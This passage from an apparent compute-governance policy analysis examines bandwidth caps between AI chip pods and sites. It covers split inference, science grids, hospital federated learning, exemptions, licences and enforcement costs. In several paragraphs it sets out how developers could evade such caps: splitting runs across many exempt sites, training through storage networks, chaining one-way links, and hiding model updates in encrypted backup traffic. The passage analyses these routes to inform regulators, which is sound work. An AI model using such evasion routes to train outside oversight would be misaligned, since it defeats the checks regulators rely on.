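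A cap at the edge of a site matters only to companies that split requests between sites. According to *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, this has been impractical because models produce too much cache to send between sites. One eight-chip copy of MiniMax-M2.5, a model with 229 billion parameters, produces about 60 gigabits per second when it reads prompts of 32,000 tokens. Newer designs produce less because most of their layers use a fixed amount of memory however long the prompt is, instead of storing a key and value for every token. MiMo-V2-Flash, a larger model, produces only 4.7 gigabits per second on the same test.

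Moonshot AI estimated how an internal model with a trillion parameters would run across separate sites. In the design, 32 fast chips at one site process the longer prompts, about half of all requests, and send the caches to 64 cheaper chips elsewhere. This traffic would average 13 gigabits per second. The company calculated these results from the model's measured speed on each type of chip, not from a working service.

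Even this reduced traffic is 13 times what Lucid Computing would allow a whole rack. It also makes site-wide caps much harder to set. For a data centre with 10,000 chips, *Prefill-as-a-Service* puts outgoing cache traffic at about 1.8 terabits (225 gigabytes) per second. Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B across two sites needs 131 gigabytes per second each way. If a regulator allowed 225 gigabytes per second in both directions, two such sites could train a large model together without any low-communication method.

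### Science grids, national computers and hospitals

Particle physics relies on links between sites more than almost any other science. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid stores and analyses data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider on computers at about 170 sites in more than 40 countries. According to CERN, total transfers across the grid have exceeded 260 gigabytes per second, an average of about 1.5 gigabytes per second per site, which is 12 times Lucid Computing's cap. A cap on every data centre would cripple this work, but a rule about AI chips would barely affect it because most of it runs on ordinary processors.

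Not all scientific networks are so fast. *Design and Empirical Evaluation of a Network-Centric, On-Premises Architecture for Earth Observation* (2026) describes tests that copied satellite data to one centre from 63 sites, including research institutions and commercial cloud regions. One of the faster institutions sent 64-mebibyte files at 2.5 mebibytes (2.6 megabytes) per second. Lucid Computing's cap would not have slowed that transfer, and with a cap of 1 megabyte per second it would have taken less than three times as long.

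National computing programmes would lose more from limits inside a site than from limits between sites. Britain's AI Research Resource began with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and researchers can run a project on either machine without joining them. But Isambard-AI has 5,448 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, which are roughly as fast as H100s. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, it could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A cap on traffic between pods of 128 chips would divide it into 43 parts, and no part could train a model using more than about a fortieth of that computation.

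The same cap would stop large simulations, which governments presumably don't want to prevent. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, assigns each block to a different chip, and exchanges the values along the edges at every step. Analysing large archives would also be slower. Passing a petabyte of images once through 43 pods would take nine months at 1 megabyte per second each, compared with a little over two days at 125 megabytes per second.

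Hospitals train models across sites because privacy law and caution keep them from pooling patients' scans. They use federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own data and sends out only the changes to the model. In a Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative project published in 2022, 71 sites on six continents trained a model to outline brain tumours using scans from 6,314 patients. Kryś and colleagues suggest car telemetry and security camera footage as other possible uses, and think that countries could cooperate in the same way without sending data across borders.

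Medical models of this kind are small. One with 30 million parameters has updates of 120 megabytes at 32 bits per number, which take two minutes to send at 1 megabyte per second. Strict bandwidth caps would therefore do little harm, and the greater risk is a badly worded definition of a cluster. MIRI's draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if their owners network them to perform workloads together, however slow the connection. If each of the 71 sites used one chip a quarter as fast as an H100, the group would have the computing power of almost 18 H100s, above the treaty's limit of 16. It would then have to move its chips into a declared facility, although the purpose of the method is to leave the data in the hospitals.

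DiLoCo descends from federated learning, and academics work on both. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and the start-up Flower Labs used a federated system called Photon to pretrain language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Many such experiments could run inside one pod, with artificially slow connections between groups of chips, but tests over the real internet with participants who own their own machines could not. Governments need this research to know how low a cap must be, but each improvement researchers find makes the cap easier to evade.

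### Exemptions and what they cost to enforce

The most obvious way to reduce the harm is to limit only the links between AI chips. The hardware makes this fairly easy, since Google already keeps storage off the networks that join its chips, and Yoon and Yu describe a similar arrangement for Nvidia's. A rule could cap the network between pods but not the storage network, so backups and ordinary cloud services would continue as before.

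But chips can train together over a storage network too. Suppose each of the 16 servers in a pod of 128 H100s has a storage connection of 100 gigabits per second. Together they can send 200 gigabytes per second, more than enough for ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B. Pods don't need to contact one another, since one can save a file that the others read. Cursor distributed updates for Composer 2 through cloud storage this way. An exemption for storage therefore has to exclude the servers that hold AI chips, or limit how they can use storage.

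The regulator could let pods read from storage quickly but write to it slowly. A pod that answers users' questions reads models and documents, which can be large, but writes mostly text. A pod that trains with others has to write its updates before other pods can read them, so a cap on writing would slow it almost as much as a cap in both directions. Inspectors would have to check each pod's equipment for enforcing the write cap. Users could no longer save checkpoints or generated video quickly, and the regulator could no longer check which models enter a pod unless it kept the fingerprinting procedure for weights.

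A similar exemption could cover split inference, in which caches travel only from the machines that process the prompt to the machines that generate the reply. A fast one-way link could carry the caches, and a slow link could carry messages back. Two pods joined this way could not exchange gradients quickly, but pods joined in a ring of fast one-way links could, because each pod could pass updates on to the next. Inspectors would therefore need a map of every such link. Reinforcement learning is a worse problem, because it sends bulky weights one way and a little text back, and the exemption would permit that pattern of traffic. The regulator would have to confirm that the data were caches, for instance by recomputing a sample.

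Size thresholds would protect hospitals and most university laboratories at almost no administrative cost, but a large developer can pretend to be many small ones. In what Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring", a developer divides a run among several cloud providers, each of which sees only its own harmless part. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP could take roughly 850 groups of 128 H100s. If the law exempted groups of that size, a developer might spread them over 850 exempt sites with good internet connections. A threshold that counts all the chips an owner or customer controls would be harder to evade, but the regulator would need to know who controls each company, and cloud providers would have to share information about their customers.

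Licences suit the few large users with a good reason for fast links, such as weather services and national laboratories. A licence could specify the link, the purpose, the hours and the amount of data. Limiting the amount is a poor safeguard by itself. An operator allowed to copy 10 terabytes every night could hide more than 800 compressed updates of 12 gigabytes in that traffic, enough to synchronise a model with 0.9 trillion parameters every two minutes on average. Encrypted backups and encrypted updates look alike from outside. Inspectors could ask the operator to restore a few randomly chosen files and compare them with the originals, but they would then see some of the data.

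A licence for a whole supercomputer requires closer monitoring. Without internal limits, Isambard-AI could reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, in a little over five days. Inspectors would have to review its job records at least every five days, or have software that stops suspicious jobs. This is feasible for a dozen public machines whose users already apply for time and describe their projects, but it would be much harder for thousands of commercial customers who change their work every day and regard it as secret.

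### What the losses would cost

Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect installing a software limit to take a couple of weeks of engineering. Their estimate doesn't include the losses to the services and research that the limit would slow down.

For split inference, recomputing the cache for 100,000 tokens takes 17 seconds on four H100s, which costs roughly 4 to 8 cents at rents of $2 to $4 per chip-hour. If one request in twenty needed this, the extra cost would average less than half a cent per request. A company that had to keep both phases at one site would also lose the benefit of using different chips at different sites, which Moonshot AI estimates at about 15% more requests for the same money.

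These figures apply to particular models and services, so we cannot scale them up to a whole economy. They also leave out the spare chips that each region would need if it could not share work with others, and the simulations that would no longer fit on any permitted machine. These may be the largest burdens. Cloud companies could supply much of the missing information from their own records: how much traffic between sites begins or ends at an AI chip, how often a conversation changes pods, and what share of non-AI jobs uses more than 128 chips at once.
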